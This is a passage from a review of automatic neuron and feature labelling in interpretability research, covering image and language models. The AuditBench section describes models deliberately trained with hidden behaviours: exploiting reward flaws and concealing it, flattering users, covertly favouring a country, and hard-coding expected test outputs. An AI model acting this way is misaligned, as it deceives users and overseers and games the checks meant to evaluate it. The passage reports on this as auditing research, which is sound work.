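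The second method, CircuitLens, finds the earlier words that helped activate a feature. One Gemma feature was active on a variety of nouns with no obvious theme. The earlier words that helped activate it included "the", "this", "that", "former" and "latter", so the feature seems to respond to things that the text has already mentioned or singled out. Another feature was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly made the model write phrases like "the basis of". If this feature's node were labelled "on", a reader of the circuit would know what activates it but not how it affects the model's output.

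Better labels didn't make individual nodes more useful for steering. Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored several kinds of labels in four layers of Gemma with FADE's intervention-based faithfulness test. None scored above 0.05 out of 1. They suggest that transcoders spread similar concepts over many features and layers, so a fair test would change a whole circuit at once.

### Following a network through training

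Automatic labelling takes little effort, so researchers can repeat it while a network is still learning. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) mainly used CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons of an image network at several points as it learned to recognise scenes. After one pass through the training pictures, the neurons responded to lines, patterns and textures, and one was labelled "zigzagged". Later, many neurons in the last block of layers had labels for objects and scenes. The change came early in training, and two of the three neurons the researchers tracked kept the same concepts for the last 30 of the 40 passes.

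The tool also measures how well the neurons cover a list of concepts that the network ought to learn. It places each neuron $j$ in CLIP's space of text embeddings, at a point $u_j$ that averages the words on the label list and gives more weight to words that fit the neuron better. For each expected concept $i$, with embedding $f_i$, it finds the nearest neuron and averages the distances:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert u_j - f_i \rVert$$

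If one neuron lies exactly at "stairs" and the neuron nearest to "garden" is 0.6 away, the average distance for those two concepts is 0.3. A low average means the neurons cover the list of concepts well.

Khan and colleagues compared a normal training run with one they had spoiled by keeping the learning rate too high, which made each adjustment to the weights too large. The final distance was 0.38 for the normal network and 0.47 for the spoiled one. The spoiled network was right only 3% of the time, so an engineer could detect this failure without labels. But the labels did give some idea of what had gone wrong, because they showed that the neurons had stayed clustered around similar concepts. The researchers suggest that falling diversity could serve as a warning during training, but one failed run isn't enough to show how reliable that warning would be.

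### A debugging session

SemanticLens gives a complete example of debugging, from a question to a changed network. Dreyer and colleagues asked whether a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, relies on the lesion or on irrelevant things in the photograph.

They first wrote a list of concepts. Some came from the rule dermatologists use, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil. Others were known distractions, such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. A CLIP model trained on skin lesions matched the concepts to the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. Neuron 403 matched "measurement scale bar", neuron 508 matched a blue plaster, and neuron 272 matched "red skin".

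A user who accepts these labels without opening the examples trusts that each neuron responds to what its label names and nothing else. The user also trusts that the list of labels is complete, but it won't include a distraction that nobody thought of. SemanticLens can flag neurons that match no label so that a person can inspect them.

Next, the researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to the network's answers on test photographs. The neurons for red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", the category for everything except melanoma. The ruler neurons counted slightly more towards "melanoma". This result applies to rulers themselves only if the neurons' label is right, and by this point a user may well have stopped thinking about the label.

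The intervention removed the 40 neurons whose labels named distractions. The user has to trust that all 40 labels are correct and that none of the other 472 neurons should have had such a label. The network loses medically useful information if one of the 40 also detects it, and it can keep using rulers if a remaining neuron also detects them.

Removing the 40 neurons slightly improved results on photographs without distractions, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. This improvement alone does not show that the network stopped relying on rulers, plasters or red skin. When Dreyer and colleagues pasted rulers and plasters onto clean photographs and tinted others red, the network was still highly sensitive to these changes. A red tint reduced its accuracy on the "other" photographs by more than 20%.

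That last result is surprising because the "red skin" neurons had counted towards "other", so a red tint should have made the network more likely to predict that category, not less. An artificial tint may affect the network differently from real reddened skin. Whether or not that explains the result, a user relying on the label and the contribution score would have expected the wrong change.

The labels led the researchers to the problem and its source in the training data, but switching off the labelled neurons did little to fix the problem. Retraining the network greatly reduced its sensitivity to distractions. The researchers used the labelled neurons' top examples to find and remove training photographs with distractions. They also pasted distractions onto random photographs during training, so that a ruler no longer indicated anything about the diagnosis.

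### Labels as leads and labels as findings

The melanoma labels were useful because the researchers used them as leads and then tested the network. Their study of the "ox" class shows how much a test can add. SemanticLens found that neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to "ox" answers, presumably because many training photographs show farmers ploughing or driving carts. From the labels alone, a user might conclude that the network would mistake a picture of a palm tree for an ox.

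Dreyer and colleagues checked by generating pictures that contained these things but no ox. They compared the network's "ox" scores for these pictures and for photographs of oxen, using AUC, where 1 means perfect separation. With only one of the three cues, the AUC was above 0.98, so a picture with just a palm tree, for example, almost never scored as high as an ox photograph. With all three together, the AUC dropped to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers for more than half of the pictures. The labels had helped identify real weaknesses, but the test was needed to measure how serious they were.

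The researchers then examined 26 more classes and found irrelevant or background concepts contributing to every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This result is based on how well neurons matched the concepts and how much those neurons contributed. It's good evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't show how often snow would make the network predict "shovel".

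Researchers can also test a lead with an intervention. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained an SAE on a system that recommends fashion products and had a language model label the features. Some features were associated with women's products. When the researchers changed the activations of these features, the balance between men's and women's products in the recommendations shifted, but the lists otherwise stayed largely the same. This is much stronger evidence than the labels that these features affect that balance.

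### Do the labels help people find things?

An auditing game is a good way to test an analysis tool. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. This is encouraging for auditing, but it doesn't show how much labelled features contributed, because the 2025 study also used methods that don't involve a model's internals, such as making the model write the user's next message.

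People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the job to an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 versions of a Llama model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions differed in how the model had learned the behaviour and how it had learned to hide it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

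The SAE tool recorded which features were most active while the model read 50 general questions, then discarded positions where the active features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers, without looking inside the model being studied. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

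SAE features helped a lot in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. When the agent could only chat with the model, it found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, the agent saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. But with each of two prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, so this example may make the tools look better than they are.

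A correct label didn't always lead to the right answer. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it's easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one, and with a label like this, the user still has to do most of the thinking.

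The agent, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. The test models are also unusual, since each had a behaviour deliberately added by a short period of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it's unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would help with ones that arise naturally.

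SAEs have also compared poorly with simple methods on narrower tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used SAE features to build probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. The features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. *AxBench*, a comparison of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues, concludes in its subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". *Position* (2026), a paper on whether tests of a model's behaviour can support safety claims, cites both studies.

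These comparisons mostly concern cases where the user already knows what she is looking for. Training a probe requires examples of the concept, and steering a model with a prompt requires knowing which behaviour she wants. Labels are more likely to help when she doesn't know, as with the palm trees behind "ox". AuditBench tested that situation in language models, and the agent still did better by asking the model many varied questions than by reading its labelled features.

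## Can a short label say what a neuron does?

Most analysis tools show one label per unit. The label may not fully describe the unit, because one unit can have several meanings, and it may not distinguish the unit from others, because many units can share a label. Users will naturally read it as a full description that applies only to that unit.

### Labels that leave meanings out

Take the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Suppose that 100 pictures in a test set activate it: 50 show cat faces, 30 show car fronts and 20 show cat legs. The set also contains 30 pictures of cats from behind and 900 of other animals and vehicles, none of which activate the neuron. Five possible labels would do as follows:

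| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| car fronts | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| cat faces | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| cats | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| animals and vehicles | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cat faces, car fronts or cat legs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, and a pipeline that has to choose a single concept labels it "cats", somebody who searches the labels for "car" won't find it. Switching the neuron off to make the network ignore cats may also change how the network handles cars.

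The best label is a full list of what the neuron responds to, but many pipelines don't allow one. CLIP-Dissect picks one entry from its word list, and Delphi instructs its explainer not to list several possible interpretations. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, but more strongly to cats, the few top examples given to an explainer may not include any cars.

Leaving out meanings also lowers a label's score. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, is rarely on, and has $K$ equally common meanings. If a label captures one of them perfectly, its correlation with the neuron on random texts is about

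$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

That gives 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five. So a label with a middling score may accurately describe part of what the neuron does.

### Writing several labels per neuron

A unit with several meanings can be given a label for each one. PRISM, a pipeline from 2025, clusters the texts that strongly activate a unit by similarity, and an explainer then labels each cluster.

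Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, split the explanation instead of the texts. Their pipeline gives a language model several roles in turn:

1. From the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, it writes one broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue.
2. It breaks this explanation into separate conditions, each of which a test could prove false.
3. It converts the conditions into embeddings and groups similar ones, so that two wordings of the same idea don't count as two meanings.
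4. For each group, it picks one explanation and tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new texts. It then looks at all the earlier attempts and their scores, and writes a more exact version.

The last step repeats. In a trial with neurons from four layers of a Llama model, the scores had almost stopped improving after about five rounds.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to four layers in each of three language models. The table gives the range of scores across layers. The scores measure how closely the predicted activations follow the real ones.

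| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Refinement improved the average score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. This is good evidence that the feedback loop helps, but it doesn't show much about whether having several labels helps, because both versions compared had the same number of labels.

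The count of meanings is harder to trust. A model instructed to keep every plausible cue will probably include some that don't matter, and the number of meanings then depends on how the cues are grouped. Stricter grouping would give the same neuron fewer meanings. One neuron in the paper received separate labels for causation and for the use of prepositions. "Because of" involves both, so these may be two meanings or one that the pipeline has split.

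Giving each neuron several labels also requires more computing and more reading. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so five labels each would make about 2.3 million labels. Refining each label over five rounds would take over 11 million tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computing may make the method impractical for very large models or for labelling every neuron.

Another response is to label something other than individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to InceptionV1 and split some of its polysemantic neurons into features with a more uniform meaning.

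### Cammarata's case for single meanings

Nick Cammarata thinks that most neurons don't need splitting. He helped to establish the view he now disputes by co-writing *Zoom In* and working on OpenAI's project to label GPT-2 XL. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published at Goodfire on 15 October 2026, he argues that many neurons looked polysemantic because researchers had poor tools and explanations. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

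His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues looked for something that cats and cars might share and found nothing. Cammarata now says that the neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. He says he saw this within seconds once he asked what single thing the pictures might have in common.

A broad enough label will fit any mixed set of examples, as "animals and vehicles" did in the table above, so the V-shape label needs to be tested on other pictures. If it is right, the neuron should activate strongly on V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and weakly on round things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also activates on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'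 Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate it too, and that round shapes push the activation in the opposite direction.

These are the right kind of tests, and they support the new label, but they don't show that a V shape is all the neuron responds to. Cat legs, the third item on the 2020 list, aren't obviously V-shaped. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. If so, a user who reads only "V shape" may overestimate the neuron's response to an ordinary V and underestimate its response to a cat.

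Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

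Under superposition, the features that share a neuron would be unrelated, so a researcher who identified one could infer almost nothing about the others. If Cammarata is right, the features are usually connected, and finding the connection makes the neighbouring neurons easier to understand.

He also blames the design of InceptionV1 for some of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret after architectural changes originally developed to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. If that result holds up, InceptionV1 was a poor guide to networks in general.

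Even when a neuron's mixture of meanings can be explained, a short label may not cover all of them. A person can understand how "do it yourself" came to share a neuron with "iy", but she couldn't predict from the label "iy" that the phrase will activate the neuron. Cammarata himself recommends describing such a neuron by a small group of related meanings. That description would be close to what NeuronScope produces, with an added explanation of how the meanings are related.

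### How many neurons have one meaning?

Cammarata estimates that about 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, OpenAI's project had interpreted 1.7% of them. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

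Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The three figures differ in what they count and in what qualifies:

| Figure | What Cammarata or OpenAI examined | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's label accounted for over half of the variance in activation |
| About 70% (2026) | A random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
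| About 90% (2026) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the criterion for the 2023 figure and puts the count at 5,203 neurons. The share of variance that a label accounts for is the square of its correlation, so a label needed a correlation of about 0.71 to pass. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail if GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or if the scorer couldn't predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The 2023 figure therefore depends on how well the models wrote and scored the labels, as well as on the neurons themselves.

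The 2026 criterion is also looser because a neuron can meet it while responding to things outside its main meaning, and someone has to judge which meaning is the main one. Under the $1/\sqrt{K}$ rule, a label for one of five equally common meanings would score 0.45, well below OpenAI's threshold. But the neuron can still count as clean under the 2026 criterion if a researcher decides that the five meanings are variants of one idea.

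With a sample of 500 neurons, chance alone would shift an estimate of 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The estimate's reliability depends mainly on how Cammarata judged each neuron and whether other people would agree.

The Qwen figure is also harder to interpret because it counts poles rather than neurons. If a neuron's two poles can have unrelated jobs, each pole could count as having one job, but a single label for the neuron would leave one of those jobs out. Even on Cammarata's own estimate, nobody would understand 20,000 to 40,000 of the poles in a network with a million.

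Cammarata describes the Qwen audit as preliminary. He has promised a companion paper with more detail on the large language models, but it had not come out when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute.

### Why the sceptics are not convinced

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and he thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

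This is partly a disagreement about words, but it has practical consequences. A researcher who wants to understand how a network learned may be satisfied knowing that "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together, but an auditor who wants to know everything that could activate a neuron needs a list that includes both and is known to be complete. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda thinks researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture.

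He also points out that a neuron's role can depend on which others are active. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with one that responds to socks. Someone reading the two labels would not learn about the plan, even though both labels would be correct.

There is some evidence that groups of neurons work as units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups that support the same computation, without specifying any behaviour in advance. It found thousands, with roles ranging from grammatical agreement and fixed phrases to copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons within a layer passed tests of whether it was both necessary and sufficient, but no group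 passed on the rest. The results support Cammarata's view that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, and suggest that for some behaviours, labels should describe groups rather than single neurons.

Cammarata himself has moved away from simple labels. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a passage from the essay that compares neurons to control flow, the part of a computer program that decides which instructions run next. On this view, a neuron matters most for what it lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks. A label such as "V shape" describes only the neuron's input.

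The dispute over superposition is also still open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a month after the essay, still names it as a cause of polysemantic neurons. Even if superposition were rare, neurons could be polysemantic for other reasons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to store only "car" and "dog", so it has enough space for both. The network could still represent a car by raising both neurons' activations, and a dog by raising the first and lowering the second. The first neuron would then respond to both cars and dogs, so no single-concept label would fit it.

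### One label for many units

A label can also be accurate and complete but fit dozens of other units equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. He analysed 722 hand-labelled SAE features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels came from researchers on an earlier project, *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

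The 722 features had only 235 different labels between them. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, "plural animate nouns" on 36 and "promotes singular verbs" on 25. Only 129 features had a label that no other feature had. (The paper's numbers don't quite add up. It lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features with one duplicate, which would make 746.)

To measure how much a label narrows things down, McCann uses bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half, so picking out one feature among $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, a person who reads that label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. The average information that a label provides is therefore

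$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Suppose there are eight features. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have the label "she", and the other two each have a unique label. Identifying one of the eight takes three bits. After reading the label, a person needs two more bits in half of the cases, one more in a quarter, and none in the rest, for an average of 1.25 bits. The labels provide the other 1.75 bits, or 58% of the total.

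For the real features, the total is 9.50 bits and the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features on average, but this number varies widely between labels. By the same formula, the label "plural nouns" accounts for about a third of the missing information, and someone looking for a particular feature with that label has to choose among 101.

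Some of these collisions would not be a problem for a tool's user, because the tool also shows the model and layer. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. A network may well represent plural nouns in many layers, and McCann accepts that such repetition can reveal something about the model.

Knowing a feature's location doesn't remove the problem, though. McCann's table places the 101 "plural nouns" features at 18 sites, an average of between five and six per site, where a site is a particular component in a particular layer. Ten features labelled "she" were all at a single site. Mixing two models doesn't explain the collisions, since the labels provided only 61.8% of the information needed even in the Gemma features alone.

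Human labellers often knew more than their labels convey. Their notes on features labelled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and the prediction of "are" or "were". The average label was just under three words long, so these details didn't fit, and users of analysis tools that display only the label don't see them.

It's hard to say how common collisions are among automatic labels, because McCann didn't measure any. He expects more of them, since a pipeline sees less evidence than these experts did and its scores don't reward it for telling features apart. But there are reasons to doubt that his percentages would carry over:

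- The features are not a random sample. Nearly all of the 15 most common labels concern singular and plural forms or gender, so the collection has an unusual number of similar features.
- Automatic labels are often longer than three words, which makes exact repetition less likely.
- McCann counts only identical wording. "Promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels, although a user would struggle to tell them apart. This makes his figures too low.

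Bouanani and colleagues found that automatic pipelines for labelling neurons in image networks produce repetitive labels, but less so when the explainer also receives contrasting images.

### Scoring a label against similar features

Detection scores can't reveal collisions because they compare texts that activate a feature with texts that don't, without testing whether the label would fit another feature equally well. McCann points out that if two features activate on the same test texts and have the same label, they must get the same score. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 for one feature even if it described the other hundred features just as well.

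He proposes a discrimination score to fill this gap. For a feature $f$, the pipeline finds the $k$ other features that activate on the most similar set of texts. For each of these neighbours $g$, it collects pairs of texts. In each pair, one text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other text $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A scorer reads the label of $f$ and estimates the probability $J$ that each text activates the feature. The score is the share of pairs that the scorer gets the right way round, averaged over the neighbours:

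$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\left[\,J(t^+) > J(t^-)\,\right]$$

Suppose $f$ responds to plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour $g$ to plural nouns in recipes. One pair might be "the roots of both equations" and "chop the onions". With the label "plural nouns", the scorer has no basis for a choice and should get about half of the pairs right. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should get nearly all of them right. (If the scorer gives both texts exactly the same probability, the formula as written counts the pair as a failure, so a pipeline should count ties as half.)

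This resembles EleutherAI's suggestion of taking counterexamples from neighbouring features. Unlike generally difficult texts, each counterexample comes from a particular feature that a user might confuse with this one.

The workload looks manageable. With four pairs for each of eight neighbours, the scorer has to judge 64 texts per feature, fewer than the 100 in Delphi's detection test. McCann's estimate of roughly 32 times the work of a single detection score seems to compare 32 pairs with one judgement rather than with a complete test.

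The discrimination score is untested on real labels, so nobody knows how well it works in practice. The result will depend on how the pipeline chooses the neighbours. If two features activate on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to test, so the method can't be applied to them.

McCann also offers a correction that needs no new judgements, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. For "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would fall to 0.009. But an explainer could easily recover the full score by changing the wording to "nouns in the plural", which gives the user no new information. The correction also penalises harmless repetition between layers. It would be more useful as a warning next to a label than as a grade.

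### Describing a whole activation in words

Longer, more specific labels would reduce both problems, but each would still be a fixed description of a single unit. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, instead describe a layer's whole activation on a particular input.

A natural language autoencoder works like an SAE, but uses text instead of a list of features. One model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The text can mention several things and can change from one input to the next, so no single phrase has to cover everything a neuron does.

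The descriptions can contain invented details because training rewards an accurate copy of the activations, which doesn't require every statement to be true. A false detail can survive if it doesn't affect the copy or if it happens to help the second model. Unlike a fixed label, a description of one activation also doesn't come with a numbered unit that a user can look up, test on other inputs, or switch off.

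## When does a label that fits its examples mislead the tool's user?

A pipeline writes a label to fit the inputs it has collected for a unit, but users often rely on the label for other purposes. They may apply it to inputs the pipeline never collected, use it to predict what happens when they change the unit's activation, or cite it in a report as if it were a permanent name. A label can describe its top examples correctly and still be wrong for all of these purposes.

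### New kinds of input

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels hold when the same content appears in another language or alphabet. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss. The two versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning, so if a feature is active on only one, the cause must be the script or how the model processes it. Translation is a less clean test because it also changes the words and grammar.

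Karne used 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. A language model paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked the results and corrected the bad ones. Karne then ran all versions through Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The features to test came from a three-step selection:

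1. For each sentence, Karne kept the features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. These two texts differ in alphabet, language and wording, so a feature that is active on both probably responds to the meaning.
2. Neuronpedia supplied a label for each feature, in the four layers where it had labels.
3. A language model sorted the labels, and Karne kept those about subject matter, such as "Olympic athletes", and dropped those about spelling or a particular language.

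This left 6,843 feature-sentence pairs. For each pair, Karne checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of the sentence and counted a miss if it wasn't.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian in Latin script | Serbian in Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
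| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian versions was 30.1%, about four times the English rate. Features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. The two scripts did not differ measurably in layer 16. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The gap between English and Serbian was wider in the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, where the miss rates in the last layer tested were 5.9% for English and 53.8% for Serbian.

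Karne warns that the differences between languages are upper bounds. The selection required a feature to be active on an English sentence and a Russian one, and the English and Russian test sentences were rewordings of those, which favoured both languages over Serbian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because the selection used no Serbian sentences.

Recording only the last token may also overstate the miss rates a user would see. A feature that is active on the word "airport" mid-sentence but inactive at the last token counts as a miss, even though a monitoring tool that reads every token would catch it.

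Karne also inspected 60 of the missed pairs by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top examples, so the labels had mostly passed the usual test. But the concept in the label was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had been active on English and Russian sentences that did not contain the concept. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. The miss rates therefore reflect both features that fail to respond to their concept in Serbian and labels that leave out part of what activates the feature in any language. Karne was the only judge and could see which script the feature had missed.

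The explainer doesn't seem to be the cause, because labels from two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, gave almost the same ratios between the scripts. Karne suspects the training data. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text online is in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, but Karne did not test this explanation directly. Tokenization may also contribute, since the model splits Cyrillic text into about 15% more tokens. Karne found that this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in how many active features the two versions share, but did not test whether it explains the misses, so it could still play a part in them.

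Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) gave a related warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They examined neurons in BERT's last layer, looking for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated each neuron most, and repeated this with different collections of text.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, the top ones were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A sensible label based on any one of these collections would have been useless for the other two.

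Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated 25 neurons in a layer of BERT and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But when they used a random direction in the layer instead of a neuron, they found a pattern in 82% of sets. So a coherent set of top examples was very weak evidence that a neuron in this layer stood for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrowness of each collection and partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

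BERT is an old model, and these were neurons rather than SAE features, but Karne's results show that the basic problem remains in a much newer model.

### Changing the unit

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour will use labels to decide which units to edit. This assumes that what activates a unit also indicates how the unit affects the output.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues first checked OpenAI's labels for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons against text inputs. All of these labels had scored at least 0.8. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each label, and they searched a large text collection for words that activated each neuron. On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also on a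 sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Their intervention test swaps activations between two texts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers run the first text again, but give the neuron the activation it had on the second. If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In general, let $M(s)$ be the model's answer to a source text $s$, and let $M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ be its answer to a base text $b$ when neuron $a$ has the activation it had on $s$. The swap succeeds if

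$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

A single neuron rarely has this much influence, so Huang and colleagues swapped whole groups. They chose common subjects such as numbers, verbs and locations, which appear in the labels of about 80,000 neurons. For each subject, they took the neurons with the best-scoring labels and measured how often swapping them succeeded. They compared the results with those for random neurons and for neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words in the test.

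Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. Choosing by labels about numbers worked better, but still far worse than choosing neurons by their activations. The activation method had an advantage because the researchers used the test inputs to pick the neurons. Even so, it shows that neurons with a real effect existed and that choosing by label did not find them.

Labels sometimes fail to predict the effect of changing a neuron, partly because some neurons have almost no effect on their own. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

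### Labels written from the output

In response to such results, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used two methods to write labels from a unit's effect on the model's output (*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*).

The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. Let $v$ be the direction that a feature adds to the layer's activations. A language model has a matrix $W_U$ that converts its final activations into one logit (score) per token. The pipeline applies this matrix directly to the feature:

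$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The feature most promotes the tokens with the highest values in $w$ and suppresses those with the lowest. An explainer receives 50 of each and writes the label.

TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts, then runs it again with the feature forced to a high activation. It averages the change in each token's logit and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most. This takes more compute than a single multiplication, but it measures what the feature does in a running model.

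The researchers compared these labels with ordinary labels based on top examples. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the model containing the feature continued phrases such as "I think" while the researchers strengthened the feature. They did the same with two random features. A second language model then used the label to pick which of the three sets of texts came from the labelled feature, so guessing would be correct a third of the time.

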